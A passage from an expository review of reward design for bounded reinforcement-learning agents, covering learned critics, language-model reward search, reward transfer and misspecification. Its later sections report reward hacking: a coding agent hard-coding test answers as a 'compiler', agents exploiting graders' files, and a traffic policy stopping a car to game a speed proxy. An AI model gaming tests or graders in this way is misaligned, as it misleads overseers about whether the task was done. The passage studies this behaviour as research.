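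The pattern is more informative than the times, which depend on the computer and would be shorter on a modern one. In the small corridors, for example, a planner that looked 11 steps ahead already acted optimally, so adding a critic could only waste computing time.

The small corridors are the least convincing case, because the critic could use the distance to the food as one of its features. An ordinary planner that used the same distance as a leaf evaluation would also have gone the right way, but the planner in the comparison didn't have it. The experiments with UCT avoid this problem, because the critic could reward or penalise only places the agent had not visited recently, actions it had seldom tried, and situations its model predicted badly.

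When the UCT agents had to learn their model during the task, the two-level agents did better at every setting tested, both with and without dark rooms. Bratman and colleagues attribute this partly to the critic's rewards, which made the agent explore persistently and so learn its model faster, whereas the ordinary planner relied on taking a random action 10% of the time. A simple exploration bonus might have produced much of the gain without a critic, since the designer could fix the bonus's size in advance.

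In the taxi task, the agent drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers the passenger to another. Correct delivery gives a reward of 1, a wrong drop-off −0.5 and every other step −0.05. The critic had 36 rewards to choose from, most of them for being at one particular square or for having the passenger in one particular place. It used Q-learning to learn which reward to give in each state. In effect, it set a series of nearby goals that a planner with little compute could reach.

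AtEase failed with the taxi agent because it looks for one reward to use throughout, and no single reward on the list helped much over a whole trip. A reward for being at the pick-up point helps at first, but then it rewards the taxi for staying there. The Q-learning critic also did badly when the taxi had to learn its own model. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the critic was learning how its rewards affected an actor that kept changing, so what it had learned went out of date.

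The largest test was Othello on six-by-six and eight-by-eight boards. The actor used UCT with 20 combinations of depth and number of simulations, and PGRD adjusted one weight for each square. Every agent played 12 trials of 30,000 games against a fixed UCT opponent. With 500 simulations of 25 moves per decision, learning the reward made the two-level agent take nearly twice as long to choose a move as an ordinary planner with the same settings. It still chose better moves than ordinary planners that used the same time for more or longer simulations, which meets the definition of strong mitigation.

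The definition compares learning a reward only with using more computation for planning. The ordinary Othello planner did not improve over the 30,000 games, while the two-level agent learned from all of them. A planner that used the same experience to learn leaf values would be a stronger baseline. Sorg's dissertation included such planners, though without equalising computing time, and found a clear advantage for learned rewards at only one of three depths. The Othello result therefore shows that learning something was worth the computation it took, but not whether a reward was the best thing to learn.

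### Rewards for agents that learn

PGRD relies on the planner's action values being a known function of the reward. In a learning agent, a reward affects behaviour only gradually, through changes to the policy. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to such agents. The policy has parameters $w$, and a second neural network with parameters $\eta$ produces an extra reward. The agent first changes its policy to earn more of the designer's reward and the extra reward combined, which turns $w$ into $w'$. It then changes $\eta$ in the direction that would have made this update more useful to the designer:

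$$\nabla_\eta J = \nabla_{w'} J \;\nabla_\eta w'$$

The factor $\nabla_\eta w'$ measures how the extra reward affected the new policy, and $\nabla_{w'}J$ measures how that policy affects the designer's score. Estimating the second would normally take new experience with that policy. To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues reused the old experience and corrected for how much more or less likely each action had become.

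They tested the method on 15 Atari games, with 50 million steps per run. The agent with a learned reward outscored the standard agent in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. It also beat an agent with a constant bonus for staying alive in 13. However, they tried up to 24 combinations of two settings for each game and reported the best, while the standard agent kept its default settings. If those trial runs count as part of the search, the Atari results show only weak mitigation.

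The results on five simulated walking and running robots are closer to strong mitigation. The designer's reward arrived only every 20 steps, in a lump, and every agent had a million steps of experience. Without tuning for each robot, the learned reward significantly improved performance in four of the five tasks and reduced it in the fifth. So when experience was the limiting resource, the benefit of the learned reward outweighed the experience used to find it in most of these tasks. The agent with the learned reward also used more computation, because it needed extra networks and a second gradient.

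Zheng and colleagues also trained the robots' policies on the learned reward without the designer's. The robots performed about as well as with both rewards in three tasks, worse in one and better in one. The learned reward must therefore have come to contain much of the information in the designer's reward, since a constant bonus alone would give a robot no reason to move forward.

### Rewards written by language models

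Adjusting coefficients can only improve a reward within a family that the designer has already chosen. Another approach is to search over reward functions written as computer programs. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best programs so far. The agent lived on a small grid where it had to drink before it could eat. Evolved rewards that used the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs outperformed the best reward from an earlier exhaustive search, and adding irrelevant random inputs slowed the evolution only slightly. The search still took a lot of computation, because testing each candidate meant simulating agents' lifetimes in several environments.

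Language models can change a program more sensibly than random alteration does. In Eureka, an early system that uses a language model this way, the model reads the task description and the simulator's code and writes a batch of reward functions. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy with each, and the model revises the reward function that produced the best policy. Training the policies takes far more computation than writing the reward functions.

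*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed by not training every policy to the end. It starts with a set of candidate rewards and one policy for each. It then repeatedly chooses which policy to train a little further, giving more time to those that score well on the designer's reward but still checking the others. On simulated control tasks, it found rewards about as good as those of human experts with as little as an eighth of the computation earlier methods used. Within a fixed amount of experience, its policies performed 56% better on average than those from methods like Eureka.

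The risk is dropping a reward that starts slowly but would have done best in the end. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the wasted training, but they assume that the policy with the best reward leads all others in total score at every stage. Their main comparisons are between search methods, and show that designers can find a good reward with less training. The evidence for the mitigation will remain weak until someone also tests an agent that has the designer's own reward and the same total training budget.

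*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports the highest success rates. The paper cites the optimal reward problem as its starting point and holds the learning algorithm fixed, so only the reward changes. In its system, ARBO, a language model agent can read the complete record of the search, including failed candidates, error messages and how each part of a reward changed during training. The agent keeps notes on what may have gone wrong and chooses which records to read before it writes the next batch of candidates. Earlier systems showed the model only a few high-scoring candidates. In seven tasks searched by one such system, 77% of candidates neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt.

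The main test consisted of ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, such as stacking blocks, opening a bottle and catching an object. The designer's reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Each search could try up to 128 rewards per task.

| Source of the agent's reward | Policies trained per task | Average success rate | Language-model tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0.014 | none |
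| Eureka | up to 128 | 0.792 | about 7,400 |
| Average of five earlier search methods | up to 128 | 0.707 | about 14,400 |
| ARBO | up to 128 | 0.918 | about 199,000 |

Training and testing one candidate took an hour on average, so 128 candidates required about 128 hours of training per task, although the researchers ran several at once on four graphics processors. ARBO's language model processed about 25 million tokens per task, some 27 times as many as Eureka's. The comparison between search methods is fair in the number of policies trained, which Li and colleagues consider the main computational burden, but not in the use of the language model.

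The rise from 0.014 to 0.918 is weak mitigation, because the agent with the designer's reward had one training run while the search had 128. A fair test would give that agent 128 times as much training, or use the other 127 runs to improve its learning algorithm. More training alone might not help much when the hands almost never succeed by chance, but the reported comparison doesn't test this. The search also trained every policy with the same random seed and reported the best of up to 128 scores, which favours rewards that happened to score well with that seed.

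A better search helped more when the designer's own measure was less informative. In traffic signal control, where delays give feedback at every step, all the search methods ended at nearly the same level. In a task that involved running a small power grid for four weeks at a time, the score depended mostly on avoiding a blackout. ARBO scored almost three times the average of the other methods there, most of which never got through a single scenario. Training with one candidate reward took only 11 minutes on this task, so the whole search needed about a day of training. ARBO gained almost nothing when it used a language model that does not reason before it answers.

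Other recent work tries to make each reward easier to write. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier methods need extensive search or human feedback because they treat a long task as a whole. It divides the task into short subtasks and has a language model write a simple reward for each. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, starts from a simplified version of an existing hand-written reward and improves it in three stages. This saves computation, but a person has already done part of the work by writing the original. Both approaches could bring strong mitigation closer by reducing the resources the search needs, but showing strong mitigation would still require a comparison with an agent that uses the same resources in another way.

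Designers can now use the same kind of search on other parts of the agent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the reward and the agent's observations together. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a reward-search method to evolve the learning rule, again by training an agent with every candidate. A designer could therefore test the original objection directly by using 128 training runs to improve the reward and another 128 to improve the learning rule, then comparing the best agent from each search.

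## What happens when the agent or its environment changes

Bratman and colleagues treat the best reward to give an agent as a function of the agent, its environment and the designer's own reward. If any of these changes, that reward is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the designer's own. But a good reward can take days of computation to find, so a designer who upgrades an agent has a reason to keep the old reward.

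Let $\theta$ be the old agent's design and $\theta'$ the upgraded one. The search for $R^*$ established that $J(R^*,\theta) \ge J(R_O,\theta)$, which leaves open how the two rewards compare for $\theta'$. Only one extreme case has a definite answer. If the upgraded agent behaves optimally for whatever reward it has, then

$$J(R^*,\theta') \;\le\; J(R_O,\theta')$$

because no behaviour scores higher on the designer's reward than the one this agent chooses when that is its reward. Somewhere between the old agent and this extreme, the benefit of the old reward must disappear, and it can turn into a loss.

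### Needless corrections and new exploits

The courier's penalty for entering the dark passage shows the milder kind of failure. Suppose someone puts lamps in the passage but leaves the courier unchanged. The courier could now get through in 6 minutes, but the penalty still makes it go around, so its score stays at −10. That is 4 points per trip worse than it could do, but a designer who watches only the score won't notice, because the score hasn't dropped. To discover the loss, the designer has to run the courier without the penalty.

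A stronger agent can also find ways to earn its reward that the weaker one could not. With the Acrobot reward for height, an agent skilled enough to hold the arm's tip just below the goal would keep earning reward there, while the designer's score fell by 1 per step. A designer who monitored only the agent's reward would see it rise and think the upgrade had succeeded.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

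Most designers choose a reward informally instead of solving the optimal reward problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed ten papers on self-driving cars. The researchers described how they had designed the reward in eight cases, and in all eight they had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove well. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Anyone who put a better learner into one of the other nine systems would have trouble telling which parts of the reward described the task and which had been adjusted to suit the old learner.

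In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how well such rewards carry over. They used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The designer's reward is 1 for each step the agent isn't hungry. The agent's reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

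The researchers trained Q-learners with 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by the designer's score, then changed one setting of the learner and ranked the rewards again. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by human experts. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Change to the learner | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
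|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Each ranking is based on ten runs per reward, and noise between runs lowers the correlations somewhat. But the researchers retested some of the most extreme cases. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, Q-learners with this reward spent roughly 94,000 steps fed when $\gamma$ was 0.8 and roughly 13,000 when it was 0.99. The designer's own reward sometimes transferred better, and it was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C.

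In a second study, 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in easy layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With the algorithm DDQN, one participant's rejected reward scored about 138,000 and their submitted reward scored about 1,000.

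Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. In the optimal reward problem, though, a reward that suits only its own learner may be exactly what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues' test also replaced each participant's chosen algorithm and settings with standard ones, so it measures how poorly the rewards transfer to other learners rather than the quality of the participants' choices. They conclude, much as Sorg does, that designers should define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting of the learner.

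In the same study, one participant's reward failed when the environment changed. It gave the agent 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. When the food is three steps from the water, an agent that walks back and forth between them earns roughly 0.67 per step. When the food is nine steps away, the agent often gets thirsty before it can eat, and the same routine earns only about 0.41. Staying at the water and drinking earns close to 0.5 in either layout, so the agent maximizes this reward by both eating and drinking in the first layout, but by only drinking and going hungry in the second. Overall, 83% of participants submitted rewards that were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did so for opposite corners.

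A reward can transfer better to a new environment if it is based on the agent's difficulties instead of the environment's layout, as the penalty on model error did between Dark Room and Windy.

### Misspecified rewards and larger networks

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied what happens when the reward stays the same and the agent improves. The researchers built nine proxy rewards, each differing from a true reward in a known way, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies, enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the results by the true reward.

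In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp and an AI controls some of them. The true reward favours short journeys, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to other cars. Large networks learned to stop the controlled car on the ramp and never merge. This raises the average speed because the many cars on the highway don't have to slow down, but the passengers stuck on the ramp have very long journeys.

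In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it dropped suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The result seems to have depended on how the proxy differed from the true reward.

| Fault in the proxy | Cases | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| The right concerns with the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same concern | 4 | 3 |
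| The right measure, applied to too small an area | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the rewards that help bounded agents usually rely on substitute measures, such as how recently the agent tried an action or how many pieces it has captured, and rewards of that kind went wrong three times out of four. Training length also mattered, not just network size. In Riverraid, when the reward put too little weight on smooth flying, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually did.

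A proxy reward can seem sound when judged by a weak agent's behaviour and still fail later. In most of the tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even among the behaviours of agents that exploited the difference between the two rewards.

What counts as failure depends on the true reward, which Pan and colleagues chose. In the insulin task, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but spent more on insulin, a result plenty of patients would prefer. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a reward that helps weak agents also harms strong ones, because they built the proxies to be faulty and did not fit them to the small networks.

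### Language models and their graders

More recent evidence comes from language models trained or tested with automatic graders. Nobody fitted these graders to a weaker model either. The graders are a proxy for what a user wants, and a model exploits them when it gets the score without doing the task.

An agent can exploit a proxy reward only if it is capable enough. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its proxy at a rate of 8%, while every instruction-tuned model with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so at 48% or more. A single model can also become capable enough through longer training. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the true reward of a model trained on a proxy peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached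 zero after two. Its proxy reward had levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps.

Above that threshold, the results differ. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same weak grader of medical answers. A reference panel of graders judged the larger models' answers to be better. But during training, the panel rejected a growing share of the points that the weak grader newly awarded, and this share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

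Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests used the features together. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was never zero, even for stronger models. It was larger for bigger programs. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000.

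This gap reflects both exploitation and ordinary incompetence. One agent produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is plainly an exploit. But a weak programmer whose features don't work together will also show a gap without exploiting anything, so some of the stronger models' advantage may come from better programming.

Reward hacking may depend more on how hard the task is for the model than on how capable the model is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, since superseded, on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and models with near-zero rates on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that exploitation rose with difficulty for most of the five models it tested. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that exploitation declined over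 successive Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had moved to harder problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is an exception, since its models exploited the tests less often on harder programming problems. The paper's explanation is that the exploits were also harder to carry out.

These findings fit together if a model tends to exploit a grader when it can carry out the exploit but can't solve the task honestly. An upgrade can make the model capable of either, so it could reduce exploitation in one task and increase it in another. This is only a conjecture. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that studies of "reward hacking" measure quite different things, and it draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models.

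An agent's training, as well as its capability, affects how often it exploits shortcuts. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on examples exploited shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%, and the one trained by reinforcement learning at 13.9%. Their training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

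### Reading the designer's goal from the reward

An upgraded agent might cope with an outdated reward if it did not take the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The reward is good evidence only about the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time taken and metres of grass crossed. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote down, $w^*$ the weights that express what the designer really wants, and $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that

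$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the designer's model of the agent, which gives the probability of each path $\xi$ when the agent has reward $\tilde w$. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ holds the feature totals along that path. The expectation is therefore the true value of the behaviour the designer expects, and designers are more likely to write rewards for which it is high. A large $\beta$ means that the designer rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about the true weights:

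$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

In the test, a designer wrote a reward for a robot that would cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot then had to cross maps on which 5% of the squares were lava. The original environment had no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, and the robot remained very uncertain about that weight. It planned for the worst case among the weights it considered plausible, and it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. This worked even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Performance was much worse when a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target labelled each square first. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

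Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast inverse reward design with the optimal reward problem. In the optimal reward problem, the agent is bounded, and the designer deliberately gives it a reward that differs from the designer's own. In inverse reward design, the designer is bounded, and the rewards differ because the designer made a mistake. They therefore model the agent as close to optimal. If the designer was compensating for a limited agent, that assumption leads to false conclusions.

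For example, suppose the upgraded courier, which can keep track of its position, wants to infer whether its designer minds the dark passage. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the designer doesn't mind, or the designer dislikes each entry as much as a 6-minute delay. It knows that the designer could have set the charge at 0 or 5 and chose 5. Let $\beta = 1$.

If the designer had a capable courier in mind, the charge would make it go round, which is worth −10. Without the charge, it would enter the passage, which is worth −6 to a designer who doesn't mind and −12 to one who does. A designer who doesn't mind would choose the charge with probability $e^{-10}/(e^{-10}+e^{-6})$, or about 0.02. If the designer had the old courier in mind, entering would take 40 minutes on average, so either designer would almost certainly choose the charge.

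| Courier the designer had in mind | Chance of a charge if the designer doesn't mind | Chance of a charge if the designer does mind | Resulting belief that the designer minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of its position | 0.02 | 0.88 | 98% |
| Loses its position | almost 1 | almost 1 | 50% |

With the wrong model of the agent, the courier becomes nearly certain of a dislike that may not exist. It could also mistake a penalty on dark rooms for an aversion to the dark. With the right model, it correctly learns nothing from the charge, so the probability of a dislike stays at 50%. The expected cost of entering is then 6 plus 3, which is less than the 10 for going round, so a courier that plans for the average case takes the passage. A courier that plans for the worst case compares 12 with 10 and still goes round, so it keeps following the old correction after the reason for it has gone.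 Asking the designer would be better, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important.

The formula can account for the agent's limits, since $\pi$ can be any model of the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to try models that plan approximately, mainly to make the method practical in larger environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) acknowledges the argument that a suboptimal agent may do better with a different reward, but in its method the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and one common goal is inferred from them. The same approach might work across agents. If a designer had written one reward for a courier that gets lost and another for one that doesn't, what the two rewards shared would probably reflect the goal, and their differences would probably reflect the couriers' limits.

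### When the designer's own reward is wrong

The optimal reward problem takes the designer's reward as correct. Sorg states this assumption explicitly, writing that the designer "understands his or her own preferences". He sets aside preference elicitation, the problem of finding out what those preferences are, although his own example of the self-driving car on the shoulder shows how designers get this wrong.

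The assumption requires only that the designer can score behaviour after seeing it. The designer doesn't have to write a reward that leads an agent to good behaviour, which many of the experts in the food-and-water study failed to do. Bowling and colleagues show that a score of the right form exists for any preferences that satisfy their axioms, and they extend the result to a designer whose experience differs from the agent's. Even when a correct score exists, the designer may not have written it down.

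In current systems for automatic reward design, the designer's reward can disagree with people's ratings of how well the agent did its task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces these systems back to the 2009 work of Singh, Lewis and Barto and compares six of them on simulated robots, using the benchmark's score as the designer's reward. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots and rated how fully and how naturally they had done each task. The correlation between the benchmark's scores and the ratings of task completion was 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

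Some high scores came from behaviour nobody would want. A robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Of 67 trained humanoid policies, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable scores, so the fault lay in the reward. The study was small and both raters were also authors, but its examples don't depend on fine judgements.

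If the designer's reward is wrong, searching for a better reward to give the agent makes the outcome worse, because the agent gets better at maximising a faulty measure. Enlarging the network in the traffic experiment had the same effect. Before the search, the agent's limits may have been protecting the designer from the faulty reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that the gap between score and natural behaviour will widen as language models become better at designing rewards, unless natural behaviour becomes part of what the models optimise.

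### Deliberate and accidental differences

DeepMind (2020) attributes the exploitation of loopholes to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Work on bounded agents starts from the opposite situation, where the task is right but the agent is flawed, and the designer changes the agent's reward to compensate. The agent behaves the same way in both cases because it maximises the reward it has, however that reward came about.

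A designer who deliberately chose the Acrobot height reward still has the original goal on record and can count how many steps a new agent takes, but one who believes that height is the goal has nothing to check it against. A designer who arrived at the reward by trial and error knows the goal but may not remember which parts of the reward were there to help a particular learner. Even a systematic search can leave the designer unsure which parts those are, because it can show that one reward outperforms 54,000 others without explaining why.

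Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a designer. Sorg sees the reward as part of the agent's design, which the designer should judge by results like any other part. The opposing view is that a separate reward gives the agent a goal that nobody has. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lists shaping, trial-and-error design and discounting among the sources of misalignment, although designers of bounded agents use all three as remedies for performance loss.

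The reward is comparable to other design choices for a fixed agent, but less so as the agent improves. A poor learning rate matters less to an agent with plenty of time to learn, and a poor search order matters less to one that can search everything. The reward matters more, because a better agent follows it more closely. An outdated reward can direct the agent's ability towards the wrong goal, rather than just wasting some of it as an outdated learning rate does.

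This is a reason to record the designer's goal and the agent's reward separately, more than a reason to give the agent the designer's reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward match an expert's. The Fish-or-Bait reward that ranked worms above fish would score very badly on such a measure, although it was the best reward for an agent with a lifetime of middling length. The measure suits the reward that states the goal, but the reward that guides the agent has to be judged by what the agent does, and judged again whenever the agent changes.

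### Options at an upgrade

The most reliable remedy is to search again for the best reward for the new agent. A full search may require testing thousands of candidates, but the designer can remove the worst risk by testing only two. The designer runs the upgraded agent with the old reward and with the designer's own, enough times to get reliable averages, and keeps whichever scores higher. This restores the guarantee of doing no worse than with the designer's reward, within the error of the estimates, but it may miss a third reward that would do better than both.

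The check has to use the upgraded agent itself, because the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues observed mean that a trend measured on smaller agents can look harmless until the point of failure. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict before training when a model will begin to exploit its reward. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates well enough to rank training plans by risk, but it isn't meant to replace the actual test. Pan and colleagues tried to detect trouble by comparing a new policy with a trusted one from a smaller network. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. A better agent should also behave differently from the old one, so a difference between the two policies doesn't necessarily indicate trouble.

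An agent can also adjust its reward continually. In the two-level design of Bratman and colleagues, a critic keeps choosing rewards for a planner. This suits gradual change, but the critic needs time to adapt, and it did badly in the taxi task when the planner's model kept changing.

Some rewards adjust automatically when the agent improves. The penalty in Dark Room depends on how badly the bird's model has been predicting, so if the designer gave the bird a model that could represent the room, most of the penalty would vanish without anyone changing the reward. Bonuses for uncertainty also fade as the agent learns. The inverse-recency bonus, however, does not depend on the limit it offsets, so a bird that became able to plan eight steps ahead would still receive it and might take detours to collect it. Where there is a choice, a designer who expects upgrades should prefer a reward that depends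 on the limitation itself.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so an upgraded agent that finds the best policy loses nothing from the shaping. An upgraded agent that still has limits may do worse, because a poor potential can slow its learning or, if it plans only a few steps ahead, mislead it as a poor leaf evaluation would. Shaping also could never have made the courier avoid the passage.

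The remaining methods limit how far an agent can go in pursuit of a doubtful reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses the common practice of penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour. As the designer relaxes this penalty, the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for combining several imperfect rewards. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* restricts training changes to directions learned from trusted data. After two passes through the data, models trained this way kept a true reward of 0.51 to 0.53, whereas ordinary training had reduced it to zero. Tighter limits suppressed exploitation more but left the model less room to adapt, so the designer gives up some of the benefit of the upgrade.

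Closing the loopholes can reduce performance less. In Thaman's benchmark, measures such as removing the agent's access to the grader's files cut the average exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success at the tasks. Combining a better reward with a larger model can also help. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lowest exploitation rate was still 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters, an improved reward and clean data.
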